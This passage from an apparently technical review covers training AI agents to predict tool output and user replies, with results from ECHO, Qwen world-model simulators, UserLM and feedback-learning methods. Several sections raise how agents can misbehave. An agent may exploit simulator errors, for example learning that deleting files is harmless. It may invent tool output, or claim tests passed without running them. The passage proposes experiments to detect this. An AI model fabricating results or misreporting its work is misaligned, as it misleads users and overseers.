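They tried this on OpenClaw, an open-source platform whose agents handle chores such as scheduling and sorting email. They generated 4,000 simulated environments from a small pool of real recordings and trained a 35-billion-parameter agent in them. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench, two tests of such chores. When the simulator was Qwen3.6-Plus, which had no world-model training, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so the quality of the simulator mattered.

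Without task-specific instructions, the simulator did little to improve the agent's tool use. The agent's score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 on Tool Decathlon and rose from 21.5 to 24.6 on MCPMark. The team then gave the simulator instructions for each task, which specified the end state that counted as success and required it to make the task harder by returning errors or withholding intermediate results. With these instructions, the scores reached 36.1 on Tool Decathlon and 33.8 on MCPMark. MCPMark has 127 tasks, so the rise from 21.5 to 33.8 amounts to about 16 more solved. Because the instructions combined facts about the environment with deliberate difficulties, the result doesn't show which of the two helped more.

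For search, the team built 1,000 environments, each based on a database of fictional facts, such as a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029. Because the facts are invented, an agent can't answer from memory and is less likely to mistake a simulated search result for a fact about the real world. On WideSearch, which asks agents to fill in tables from the real web, the 35-billion-parameter agent's score for correct cells rose from 34.0 to 50.3, and a 397-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 70.1 to 74.0.

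Over the first 60 training steps, the smaller agent also did better than the 45.6 reached by an agent trained against a live search engine. The team had told the simulator to write search snippets that never quite answered the question, so the agent learned to open the pages, and its page extractions rose from 2.5 to 4 per task. The live engine's snippets often contained enough information, and extractions fell to 1.5. The better result therefore doesn't mean that the simulator was more realistic. An agent might also learn to open pages if a real search engine's snippets were cut short.

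### Prediction as a warm-up

In the second use, the same model learns to predict and then acts. Zuo and colleagues took an internal 35-billion-parameter checkpoint that had been through general fine-tuning, applied only the RL stage of world-model training, and tested it as an agent with no further training. During the RL stage, the model called no tools and only predicted single observations.

| Test | Before | After |
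|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software issues) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch (correct cells) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (digital chores) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (digital chores) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software tools) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The world-model training contained no data from the environments behind the last three tests. For evidence of the mechanism, the team examined the model's predictions of what commands would do, which appeared in its reasoning on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, both versions had to fix a mail server that was rejecting a mailing list's address. The earlier version predicted that changing the routing table would be enough and kept adjusting routes until it ran out of time.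 The later version predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the routes, and it repaired the list of valid recipients instead.

This is the closest of these results to Lang's claim, because training on prediction improved action directly, but it lacks a comparison with the same amount of RL on another reasoning task. The released Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of the same size with no world-model training, scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench in the simulator experiments. The warm-up therefore brought the internal checkpoint roughly to the released model's level. *ECHO* (2026), which Zuo and colleagues cite as independent support, instead adds a loss on terminal output during ordinary RL.

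### One model or two

A separate simulator is expensive to run because it has to read the whole history and write a full observation at every step. In the OpenClaw experiment, a 397-billion-parameter simulator served a 35-billion-parameter agent. Running the same command in a real terminal costs almost nothing. The case for simulators is stronger where developers cannot access the real environment or where a mistake would be irreversible, and Zuo and colleagues say their own case does not rest on saving money. A unified model needs no second model in training or in use, although it generates extra tokens if it predicts the result of each action before taking it.

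The simulator gives developers control over rare events. One of the team's prompts specifies a machine with 2 GB of free disk space, on which a software installation downloads normally and then fails while unpacking. A developer could wait a long time to collect many such failures from real logs. A unified model learns about them only if they appear in the records it trains on.

The drawback is that RL rewards whatever works in the simulator, including actions that work only because of its mistakes. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give the example of an agent that deletes report.txt. The deletion may print nothing, but a later attempt to read the file should fail. A simulator that loses track of the deletion could return the file's contents, and an agent trained there might learn that deleting files is harmless. Zuo and colleagues tested their agents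 in real environments, where scores rose. That shows the benefits of training outweighed any bad habits, but the agents may still have picked some up. Long and colleagues check more directly by replaying the agent's simulated actions in the real environment to see whether they remain valid. The actions remained valid more often when the simulator kept an explicit record of the environment's state than when a model worked from a single prompt.

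Large organisations have more hidden state than a prompt can hold. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) let the simulator look things up in the real system through read-only tools before it predicts the result of an action. When they used it to choose between courses of action, task success was on average 12.4 percentage points higher than with a trained world model based on the Qwen team's approach. The advantage comes from using the result of each lookup to choose the next. If a customer record points to an account, the account to a policy and the policy to an exception, with ten possibilities at each step, the simulator needs at most four lookups, while a method that must pick all its documents in advance may need hundreds.

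A unified model makes wrong predictions too (more than one in five in the terminal test), but the real environment corrects each one as soon as the model acts. Agents may also make poor use of a separate predictor when planning. Zuo and colleagues cite a study by Qian and colleagues (2026) in which agents that could call a world model as a tool failed to benefit from its predictions. A developer could combine the two designs, for example by using a simulator for dangerous or rare situations and training the agent itself to predict in all others.

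### Whose interactions the records hold

Interaction records cost less to produce as they become less realistic. The survey by Li, Wang and colleagues covers sources ranging from agents in the real target environment, including one collection of 1.06 million web trajectories, to a single language model that plays the user, the agent and the environment. Most of the data behind these three systems comes from environments that researchers ran themselves. Qwen's public recordings are a partial exception, but none of its seven domains treats a person's reply as the observation to predict. The customers in Tau-Bench are also language models. These experiments therefore provide a good deal of evidence about predicting software output, such as error logs, but very little about predicting how a person reacts when, for example, an export button stops working.

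All three also stop training before deployment. Zhang and colleagues collected their alternative actions around the expert's demonstrations and did not collect more once the model had improved. Copet and colleagues used trajectories from earlier versions of CWM in later fine-tuning and found this useful, but they collected those trajectories in the laboratory and selected them for quality. The Qwen team lists as future work a continuing loop in which the agent seeks out situations that the world model predicts badly and the world model generates harder tasks for the agent. Testing the online part of Lang's idea would require running such a loop with real users and comparing it with further training on the same amount of old records.

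## Predicting tool output during reinforcement learning

RL for agents commonly uses tool output as input but computes no loss on it. *ReToolSQL* (2026), for example, trains agents that query databases and masks every token the database returned out of the loss.

*ReToolSQL* gives two reasons for the mask. Without it, the model would memorise rows from the training databases instead of learning how to inspect a new one. The returned tokens would also corrupt the policy gradient, the update that makes tokens from successful rollouts more likely and tokens from failed rollouts less likely. That update makes sense for commands, because the model chose them, but it would also make an accurate error log less likely whenever the attempt failed.

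A separate loss avoids the problem with the policy gradient by raising the probability of every log, whether or not the attempt succeeded. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann et al., 2026) added such a loss to the training of terminal agents at Microsoft Research. It is the closest experiment so far to Lang's loop, because each update uses the results of the model's own latest commands, but it ran in software containers in a laboratory, with no users.

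### The objective

ECHO starts from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method for language models. The model makes a group of attempts at each task, 16 in this case, and a program called a verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it worked and 0 if it didn't. GRPO then compares each reward $r^{(i)}$ with the rest of its group to get an advantage:

$$\hat A^{(i)} = \frac{r^{(i)} - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

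If 2 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Training raises the probability of every action token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it in an attempt with a negative one. It clips the update so that one batch cannot move the probabilities too far. All the action tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so training penalises a sensible command in a failed attempt as much as the mistake that caused the failure. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

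ECHO adds a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ECHO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}}(\theta;\mathcal{O}'), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{O}'}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the rollout, and $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{O}$ are the sets of positions that hold action and observation tokens, respectively. Because the preceding tokens $x_{<t}$ include the history and the latest command, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Env}}$ is the world-model loss $-\log p_\theta(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$, averaged over tokens. The subset $\mathcal{O}'$ excludes the stock warnings that the agent's control program prints when it cannot parse a command, because the model memorised them within about 60 training steps. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much prediction counts relative to reward.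 The main text gives it as 0.05 throughout, but an appendix lists 0.02 for the run that started from an expert-trained model.

The extra loss term needs no new rollouts or second forward pass. The logs are already in the rollouts GRPO collected. To find the probability of each action, the trainer must already run the whole rollout through the model, including the logs, because later commands depend on earlier output. This pass produces a distribution over the next token at every position. Ordinary GRPO ignores the distributions at observation positions, while ECHO uses them to look up the probability of the token that actually came next. Both losses then share one backward pass. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the extra time for a similar method at 10.7 seconds on a training step of about 505 seconds, or 2.1%.

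### How much a log can teach

A rough estimate shows why the discarded logs might matter. Shrivastava and colleagues report that often fewer than 15% of their 8-billion-parameter model's training rollouts succeeded. At a success rate of 15%, a pass/fail reward carries at most

$$-0.15\log_2 0.15 - 0.85\log_2 0.85 \approx 0.61 \text{ bits}$$

per rollout. Now suppose the terminal returned 3,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, and the model's loss on them averaged 0.3 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) That loss is typical of the models before training, which scored between 0.24 and 0.46 on three sets of tasks. The log would then carry 3,000 × 0.3 / ln 2, or about 1,300 bits, some 2,100 times as much as the reward.

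The ratio overstates the benefit. Some of those bits, such as arbitrary file names and byte counts, are unlearnable, and during training the loss levelled off at 0.05 to 0.10 nats per token. Most of the others are irrelevant to the task, such as the exact wording of a package installer's progress messages. Even if only one bit in a thousand helped, the log would provide about twice as much useful information as the reward. But the log doesn't specify a goal, so it isn't clear that it could replace the reward.

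### Results with a reward

Shrivastava and colleagues trained on 8,770 terminal tasks, such as processing data or setting up software, and kept only tasks that GPT-5 could solve at least once in 16 attempts. The agent had up to 16 turns per task, and unit tests on the final state of the container decided the reward. They used three starting models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, and a version of Qwen3-8B already fine-tuned on about 15,000 demonstrations from GLM-4.6, a stronger model. They trained each one for 500 steps with GRPO, once with the prediction loss and once without.

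The work on Code World Model lacked this direct comparison. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded under GRPO alone, then under ECHO.

| Starting model | Held-out tasks like those in training | Internal development tasks | OpenThoughts-TBLite | TerminalBench-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 → 63.7 | 16.2 → 18.9 | 9.5 → 11.4 | 2.70 → 5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, expert-trained | 63.5 → 73.1 | 18.8 → 22.7 | 11.6 → 12.9 | 7.64 → 7.87 |
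| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 → 65.0 | 17.9 → 19.8 | 9.8 → 15.1 | 5.17 → 10.79 |

ECHO scores higher in all twelve cells, but the headline claim of doubled scores on TerminalBench-2.0 rests on few successes. Each model tried the benchmark's 89 tasks five times. Out of those 445 attempts, the 8B model went from 12 successes to 23 and the 14B model from 23 to 48. The standard error on each score is about 1.5 points, so the 8B gain could be due to chance, though the 14B gain probably isn't. Shrivastava and colleagues don't report the variation between repeated training runs, which would add uncertainty. The 8B model's gain of nearly nine points on the held-out tasks is stronger evidence than its gain on TerminalBench-2.0.

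Starting from the expert-trained model, ECHO had 35 successes on TerminalBench-2.0 and GRPO had 34. ECHO solved slightly fewer of the tasks at least once in three tries, 13.82% against 14.38%. One explanation is that the model had already learned much of what prediction teaches from the demonstrations. Qwen3-8B with ECHO and no demonstrations roughly matched the expert-trained model with GRPO on the first three tests, and made up half the difference on TerminalBench-2.0. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that models learn both familiarity with terminals and strategy from experts, such as when to inspect a file and when to stop, but learn only the familiarity from prediction. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, because ECHO still added 9.6 points on the held-out tasks when starting from the same expert-trained model.

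To check that the models had learned how terminals behave, the team measured their prediction loss on 2,168 rollouts by a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. On tasks like those in training, ECHO cut the 8B model's loss from 0.29 to 0.07 nats per token, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 75% to 93%. On the two less familiar sets, the loss fell from 0.46 to 0.32 and from 0.35 to 0.25. The 14B model's loss fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on the familiar tasks, and from 0.39 to 0.31 and from 0.30 to 0.23 on the other two sets.

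GRPO alone barely changed the prediction loss, although it raised the 8B model's success on the held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%. Agents at this level can therefore get much better at acting without getting better at predicting text, so a developer who wants a small agent to predict accurately shouldn't count on reward to teach it. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which covers far more general agents.

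Qwen3-8B also learned in fewer steps with ECHO, reaching GRPO's best combined score on the three internal tests in 240 steps instead of 460. Its timeout rate on TerminalBench-2.0 fell from 19.8% to 9.0%. At 14B, however, both methods peaked at step 380, and timeouts rose slightly with ECHO.

The results from Shrivastava and colleagues support adding observation prediction to RL, but they don't measure the value of using fresh, on-policy rollouts. The researchers did not train a model to predict an equal number of old rollouts, or another model's rollouts, during the same RL.

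### Training without a verifier

The team then trained its best 8B checkpoint for up to 100 more steps on the observation loss alone, with no reward. The model still acted, but the loss did not depend on which commands it chose or whether an attempt succeeded. Its actions could improve only through the weights that action and prediction share.

| Tasks used for adaptation | Rollouts used | Best change in success, points |
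|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks like those in training | All | +3.8 |
| PyTerm, tasks centred on writing Python scripts | Valid tool calls only | +10.0 |
| Internal development tasks | Valid tool calls only | +5.2 |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | Valid tool calls only | −3.9 |

For PyTerm, the team adapted the model on 828 tasks and tested it on 100 others, starting from a success rate of about 11%. A ten-point rise is hard to attribute to chance, even though picking the best change in each run inflates the results. The starting checkpoint had already been trained with rewards for 500 steps, so the experiment tests whether a competent agent can keep improving without a verifier, which is easier than learning to act from scratch.

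All three runs on unfamiliar tasks needed a filter that kept only rollouts in which every tool call was valid. On harder tasks, the agent more often produced malformed commands and fell into loops, so the loss trained it to model its own failures. A program can apply the filter easily, without checking whether the task succeeded, but a developer still has to judge which experience is worth learning from. The filter was also not enough to make the method work on TBLite. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect this is because much of TBLite depends on files, settings and processes that the output doesn't show, whereas Python tracebacks point directly to the next repair, but they did not test this explanation.

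Too much weight on prediction can also harm the policy. The team tried seven values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.2 and found that 0.01 to 0.05 worked best. Below that range, the prediction loss had little reliable effect. At 0.1, the policy stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2, runs could collapse into rollouts whose output was easy to predict and useless for the task. The prediction loss never directly credits a command for producing predictable output, so the collapse presumably came through the shared weights. It still raises the question of whether such training can push a model to make its environment more predictable.

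### Choosing what to predict

Part of the difficulty is that cross-entropy produces its largest gradients on the tokens a model predicts worst, and in a tool's output those are often random. Suppose a shopping site returns a product code and the model gives the correct next token in the code a probability $p$ of 0.001. The gradient of the loss on that token's score has size $1-p$, here 0.999, which is close to the maximum, so training pushes the model strongly to learn a code it may never see again.

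Lu and colleagues replace the loss $-\log p$ with the absolute error $1-p$, whose gradient has size $p(1-p)$. For the product code, this is about 0.001, so training on it barely changes the model. They also clip the loss, dropping every token the model already gives a probability above 0.2. They apply the loss to the 75% of steps where the agent was least certain what to do, and give prediction more weight on tasks where the agent does badly.

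The loss no longer rewards the model for accurate probabilities. For a machine that restarts successfully 86% of the time, an absolute-error loss is lowest when the model predicts success with certainty. Clipping removes that push towards certainty, but it also stops training on the word "success" once its probability passes 20%. The loss may improve the policy but still leave the model poor at forecasting, which matters to a developer who wants to plan with the predictions.

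Lu and colleagues also ran controls to test whether the gains came from predicting the results of actions or just from training on more text. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, their full method raised success from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld, the simulated household, and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop. When they shuffled the observations, so that each action was paired with another action's result, the scores were 72.2% on ALFWorld and 61.2% on WebShop. With random tokens as targets, they were 69.8% and 60.8%. So roughly three quarters of the gain on ALFWorld and nine tenths of the gain on WebShop depended on matching each action with its own result. This is the best evidence so far that Lang's choice of target helps by more than supplying extra data, although the shuffling doesn't show that the actions must be the model's own.

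*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang et al., 2026) changes what the agent learns to predict. Before acting, the agent lists three beliefs about the environment and three open questions. A search over recorded interactions finds relevant evidence, and a 30-billion-parameter model writes a short text that corrects the beliefs and answers the questions. The agent learns to produce that text in a fine-tuning stage before RL begins. For example, one question might be whether a microwave must be open before it can heat an apple. The answer may come from a different attempt, whereas the next observation would have shown only that the agent had picked up the apple.

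Unlike a raw record of what the tool returned, these written targets can be wrong. In a sample of the texts, a majority vote of three language models judged the claims supported by the evidence in 80% of cases. People judged them supported in 70% of cases in a smaller sample.

In *Model What Matters*, Ran, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep the original text but train the agent to predict only part of it. They split each observation into sentences or web page blocks, show the model one piece at a time, and measure the probability it assigns to the agent's actual next response. The agent learns to predict only the pieces for which this probability is well above the observation's average. A further weight reduces the loss on pieces the agent already predicts confidently.

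The next table gives each method's gain in percentage points over plain next-observation prediction in the same study.

| Method | Target | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Clipped absolute error | 1.5B: 9.4 on ALFWorld, 11.4 on WebShop | Comparison made only at 1.5B |
| Cai and colleagues | Text based on the agent's questions | 1.5B: 6.3 on ALFWorld, 6.2 on WebShop | 7B: 3.4 on both |
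| Ran and colleagues | Selected parts of the observation | 1.7B: 1.45 on one-step questions, 4.35 on multi-step questions, 2.80 on WebShop | 8B: 1.39, 2.33 and 2.20 |

The methods can't be ranked by their gains, because the baselines differ. Lu and colleagues' plain cross-entropy version scored 68.5% and 57.2%, below GRPO alone, so part of their large gain comes from reversing the drop caused by plain cross-entropy. Much of that drop may be due to the high weight they gave the prediction loss, up to 1 compared with ECHO's 0.05, although the two methods average their losses differently. Ran and colleagues used a weight of 0.02 and found smaller gains from their more selective target. Lowering the weight may therefore solve a good part of the noise problem by itself.

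ECHO gave mixed results on multi-step search questions. In Ran and colleagues' runs, the 1.7B model's score fell from 18.88% to 17.71%, while the 8B model's rose from 35.79% to 38.15%. Search results are harder to predict than terminal output, as the Qwen team also found. A developer might therefore have the model predict terminal logs in full but select more carefully which web content it predicts.

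Selection requires scoring each piece separately, which takes extra passes through the model and loses part of ECHO's saving in computation. The score also depends on what the agent did next. If the coding agent overlooked the one log line showing that the export button was broken, that line would do little to explain the agent's next command, and the filter would probably discard it. Ran and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures correlation with the agent's response and may not identify the feedback that should have changed that response.

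### Whether the model learns to invent output

Many practitioners mask tool output because they worry that the model will learn to invent it, a separate concern from noise. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook based on the author's own training runs, warns that a model trained on tool results learns to "hallucinate the environment". It writes a plausible result itself instead of calling the tool. A web agent might make up a price or a confirmation page, and the developer would see no sign of trouble because the loss still falls smoothly. Verma gives this as a rule for supervised fine-tuning, and the chapter on masking offers no measurement to support it.

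ECHO's results count against the strong version of the warning. Unit tests check the actual state of the container, so success should have fallen if agents had commonly replaced real commands with imagined output. Instead, it rose in all twelve comparisons. The runs without a verifier are stronger evidence because they had no reward to correct the habit. After up to 100 steps of training only on observations, the agents did better on three of the four sets of tasks. Invented output might have contributed to the fall on the fourth, TBLite, but the success rate alone is not enough to tell.

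The set-up may also explain why fine-tuning and ECHO would differ. In a typical agent, the model ends its turn after a tool call, and the control program inserts the result after a marker that opens the tool's turn. If the loss covers only the text after the marker, the model learns what a tool is likely to print once its turn has begun, but isn't trained to open that turn itself. If a developer forgets the mask and trains on everything, the model also learns to write the marker, which could well produce the behaviour Verma describes.

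However, prediction training can damage an agent's behaviour until it is trained to act again. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5B model to predict next observations, then trained it to imitate only 32 demonstrations. It succeeded on 3.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 12.0% without the prediction stage. After later RL, the model with the prediction stage did better, at 76.8% compared with 74.0%. The initial drop could have come from forgetting the correct format as easily as from inventing observations.

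A milder form of the problem could also persist in ECHO. An agent that predicts test results accurately has less reason to run the tests, and may tell the user that they passed without running them. With ECHO, the expert-trained model averaged 37.7 turns on TerminalBench-2.0 instead of 66.3, a 43% reduction, while its success hardly changed. It may have wasted fewer commands, or it may have skipped checks and either given up or claimed success sooner. Shrivastava and colleagues do not report how often an agent claimed a result it had not observed.

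An experiment could settle this by training matched agents with and without the observation loss, plus a control agent with shuffled observations. It would then test them on cases where a reasonable prediction would be wrong, such as a routine installation that fails at the last step or a test suite that almost always passes but fails this time. The researchers would count how often each agent writes tool output itself and how often it reports a result that appears nowhere in its record. Repeating the test with supervised fine-tuning, and with and without loss on the turn markers, would show whether Verma's warning applies to observation prediction in general or to a fault in the mask.

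If 5% of an ordinary agent's rollouts contain an unsupported claim, detecting a rise to 8% four times out of five would take about 1,050 rollouts per agent, or somewhat more because attempts at the same task resemble each other. One round of ECHO's internal evaluations produces 2,168 rollouts per model, so if the team kept the logs, counting the unsupported claims in them could give a first answer without any new training.

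## Predicting users and learning from their replies

Researchers can reset a software container, run the same command again and usually get the same output, but they can't do this with a person. Once a user has read a bad answer, nobody can find out how they would have replied to a better one instead. Users could also reasonably respond to the same answer in many different ways. The user with the broken export button complained, but could just as easily have pasted an error message or closed the window. The response also depends on things the user knows but doesn't type.

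*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) measured how much users leave out of their messages. In the study, 1,058 people used chatbots for tasks of their own choosing and privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. One participant asked for help preparing for a trip. The notes showed an anxious, inexperienced traveller who found the resulting checklist generic and noticed that it ignored the conference the trip was for. The next message only asked for a structured breakdown. A language model rated how fully users' messages covered their notes, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.22 for reasons and only 2.00 for reactions to the previous answer. Three frontier models tried to infer the notes from the conversation, and their guesses scored 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions.

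Because users' intent is hidden, a model can be right on average and still be wrong about most individual users, just as it can with the machines in the restart example, whose condition is hidden.

Observation prediction raises $\log p(o \mid x, y)$, where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the assistant's answer and $o$ is the user's reply. Training on rewards or distilled feedback instead uses $o$ as evidence of whether $y$ was good, and changes the probability of $y$.

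### Predicting the reply

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM to write the user's side of a conversation. They used 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. The model received a short description of what the user wanted and had to produce each user message or end the conversation. No person's conversations appeared in both the training and test data.

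Without the description of the user's goal, the 8-billion-parameter UserLM had a perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) of 5.60 on unseen WildChat users, compared with 26.19 for a Llama assistant of the same size. On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, the scores were 14.92 and 40.25. UserLM's perplexities correspond to losses of 1.72 and 2.70 nats per token. ECHO's 8B model reached losses of 0.07 on familiar terminal tasks and about 0.3 on less familiar ones. The comparison is rough because the tokenisers and training differ, but the gap is very large.

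Giving UserLM a description of the user's goal lowered its perplexity to 4.33 on WildChat and 7.42 on PRISM. A deployed assistant would not have such a description, because GPT-4o wrote each one after reading the whole conversation, including the messages UserLM had to predict. The scores without the description are closer to what a deployed assistant could achieve, although they also include opening messages, which an assistant does not need to predict.

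Naous and colleagues got better user models by starting from a base model than from one already trained as an assistant. Starting from the 8B assistant gave a perplexity of 27.25 on PRISM, well above either of UserLM's scores. Training a model to write complete, tidy answers seems to make it worse at predicting users, who don't write that way. This poses a difficulty for Lang's proposal, in which the deployed assistant is also the predictor.

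Replacing GPT-4o with UserLM as the simulated user also lowered the GPT-4o assistant's success rate on a set of maths and coding tasks from 74.6% to 57.4%. Some of this drop probably occurred because UserLM was vague in the way real users are. Some may come from UserLM's faults, since it conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added requirements that weren't in the task.

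The training signal matters a great deal. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line in everyday two-person conversations. They rewarded it either for the log-probability it gave the real line or for a judge's score of how well its own line matched the real one in meaning and content. They tried each reward with and without reasoning before the prediction.

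Reasoning complicates the log-probability version because the model samples its reasoning, $z$, before predicting the line. They therefore maximised a lower bound:

$$\log p(o\mid x)=\log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p(o\mid x,z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(o\mid x,z)\big]$$

Training raises the probability the model assigns to the real line given the sampled reasoning. It also reinforces reasoning that gave the real line a higher probability than the other samples in its group did.

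| Training signal | Reasoning | Mean log-probability of the real line | Win rate against the real line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | No | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Log-probability | No | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability | Yes | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's score | No | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score | Yes | −10.2 | 0% |

The win rate is how often two human annotators preferred the model's line to the real one, so 50% means the two lines did equally well. With only 100 conversations per model, the 2.5-point advantage from reasoning could easily be due to chance, although reasoning also improved log-probability.

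The judge's scores rose throughout training while prediction got worse. The models learned to write long, over-polite lines, and sometimes offered several alternatives in brackets. The judge was another 3B model. Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to fool, so a stronger judge might have done less damage. Exact matches and executable checks kept the Qwen team's judge accurate, but no such check exists for what a person might say next.

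Jin and colleagues tested how much users' private notes help with prediction. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each guessed the user's next message, and another model scored its similarity to the real one from 0 to 100. Adding the notes to the conversation raised the average score from 21.6 to 30.6. The gain varied from 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 14.2 for Claude Opus 4.6.

So hidden thoughts matter, but they don't make people easy to predict. The low scores also don't show that the models estimated users' behaviour badly. A model could assign exactly the right probabilities to a complaint, a question and a thank-you, guess the most likely one, and still score close to zero whenever the user did something else. Log-probability measures how accurate those probabilities are, which is a good reason to prefer it.

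### Using the reply to judge the answer

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, leave the user's words out of the loss. They put the reply into the prompt, tell the model to use it as guidance, and recompute the probability of each token in the original answer. For the token $y_i$, the training signal is

$$A_i=\log \pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})-\log \pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

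A positive value makes the token more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely. The model is its own teacher, so the method needs no separate reward model or new answer.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and demands a YES or NO. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model originally gave YES a probability of 0.60 and the comma after it 0.70. With the complaint in its context, it gives them 0.66 and 0.05. The training signal is ln(0.66/0.60), or +0.10, for YES and ln(0.05/0.70), or −2.64, for the comma. Training therefore barely changes the probability of YES but strongly lowers that of the comma. Most of the probability the comma loses should go to stopping after YES. A reward of −1 for the whole answer would have penalised YES as well.

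The instruction to treat the reply as guidance is essential. Suppose the model gives a wordy answer 70% of the time, and users complain after 40% of wordy answers and 1% of one-word answers. By Bayes' rule, an answer that drew a complaint is 99% likely to have been wordy. A model that only predicted conversations accurately would therefore raise the probability of the wordy answer from 0.70 to 0.99 after seeing the complaint. The signal would be about +0.35, and training would reinforce the answer the user objected to. The signal has the correct sign only because the model follows the instruction and works out how it should have answered.

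Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on about 50,000 real exchanges from WildChat. One set of exchanges came from conversations that others had selected because users expressed dissatisfaction or asked for revisions. The other set was a random sample of the same size. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
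| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and they nearly disappear on random conversations. Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts. Copying the recorded answers doesn't explain the AlpacaEval improvement, because ordinary fine-tuning on those answers cut the score to 18.9. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in WildChat, so the training used old logs of real users replying to other models, not replies from the trained model's own deployment.

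The same team also tested online learning, but with simulated users. Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the results. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, Qwen3-4B soon adapted.

Any method that learns from replies misses what users keep to themselves. Jin and colleagues found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in participants' private notes but only 450 in their messages. They had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answers and trained Qwen3.5-4B to prefer the new versions. After correction for style, Qwen3.5-4B won 43.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard when the rewrites were based on the messages and 48.1% when they were based on the notes. Part of this difference may be due to the notes supplying more than twice as many cases to learn from.

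*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent while people use it. Each new request contains the user's reaction to the previous answer. A separate judge model reads both and votes +1, 0 or −1 several times, and the majority becomes the reward. If the reaction contains a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also writes a short hint. The system adds this hint to the original prompt, and the agent with the hint serves as the teacher for the same agent without it. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, also trains on its users' behaviour.

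Rewards are available after almost every turn, but each one reduces the turn to a single number. Hints contain more information but are rarer, so the system uses both and adds their losses. It also chooses the hint that makes the teacher's most likely next words overlap most with the student's. Otherwise, the teacher may give high probability to words the student would almost never produce, which makes training unstable.

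For the test, Qwen3-32B simulated a student who disliked answers that looked machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to satisfy a user three times in a row. When the three users shared one model, training with both rewards and hints took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for rewards alone and 29.7 for hints alone. Two systems that stored notes instead of updating the model's weights took 14.5 and 14.9 sessions.

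When each user had a separate model, the combined method took 15.0 sessions and both note-taking systems took 15.1, so changing the weights was no faster than keeping notes for a single user. The preferences were unusually simple, and a real user's may take much longer to learn. For example, the teaching assistant counted any grading response of at least 100 tokens as detailed enough.

### Whether predicting users makes an assistant better

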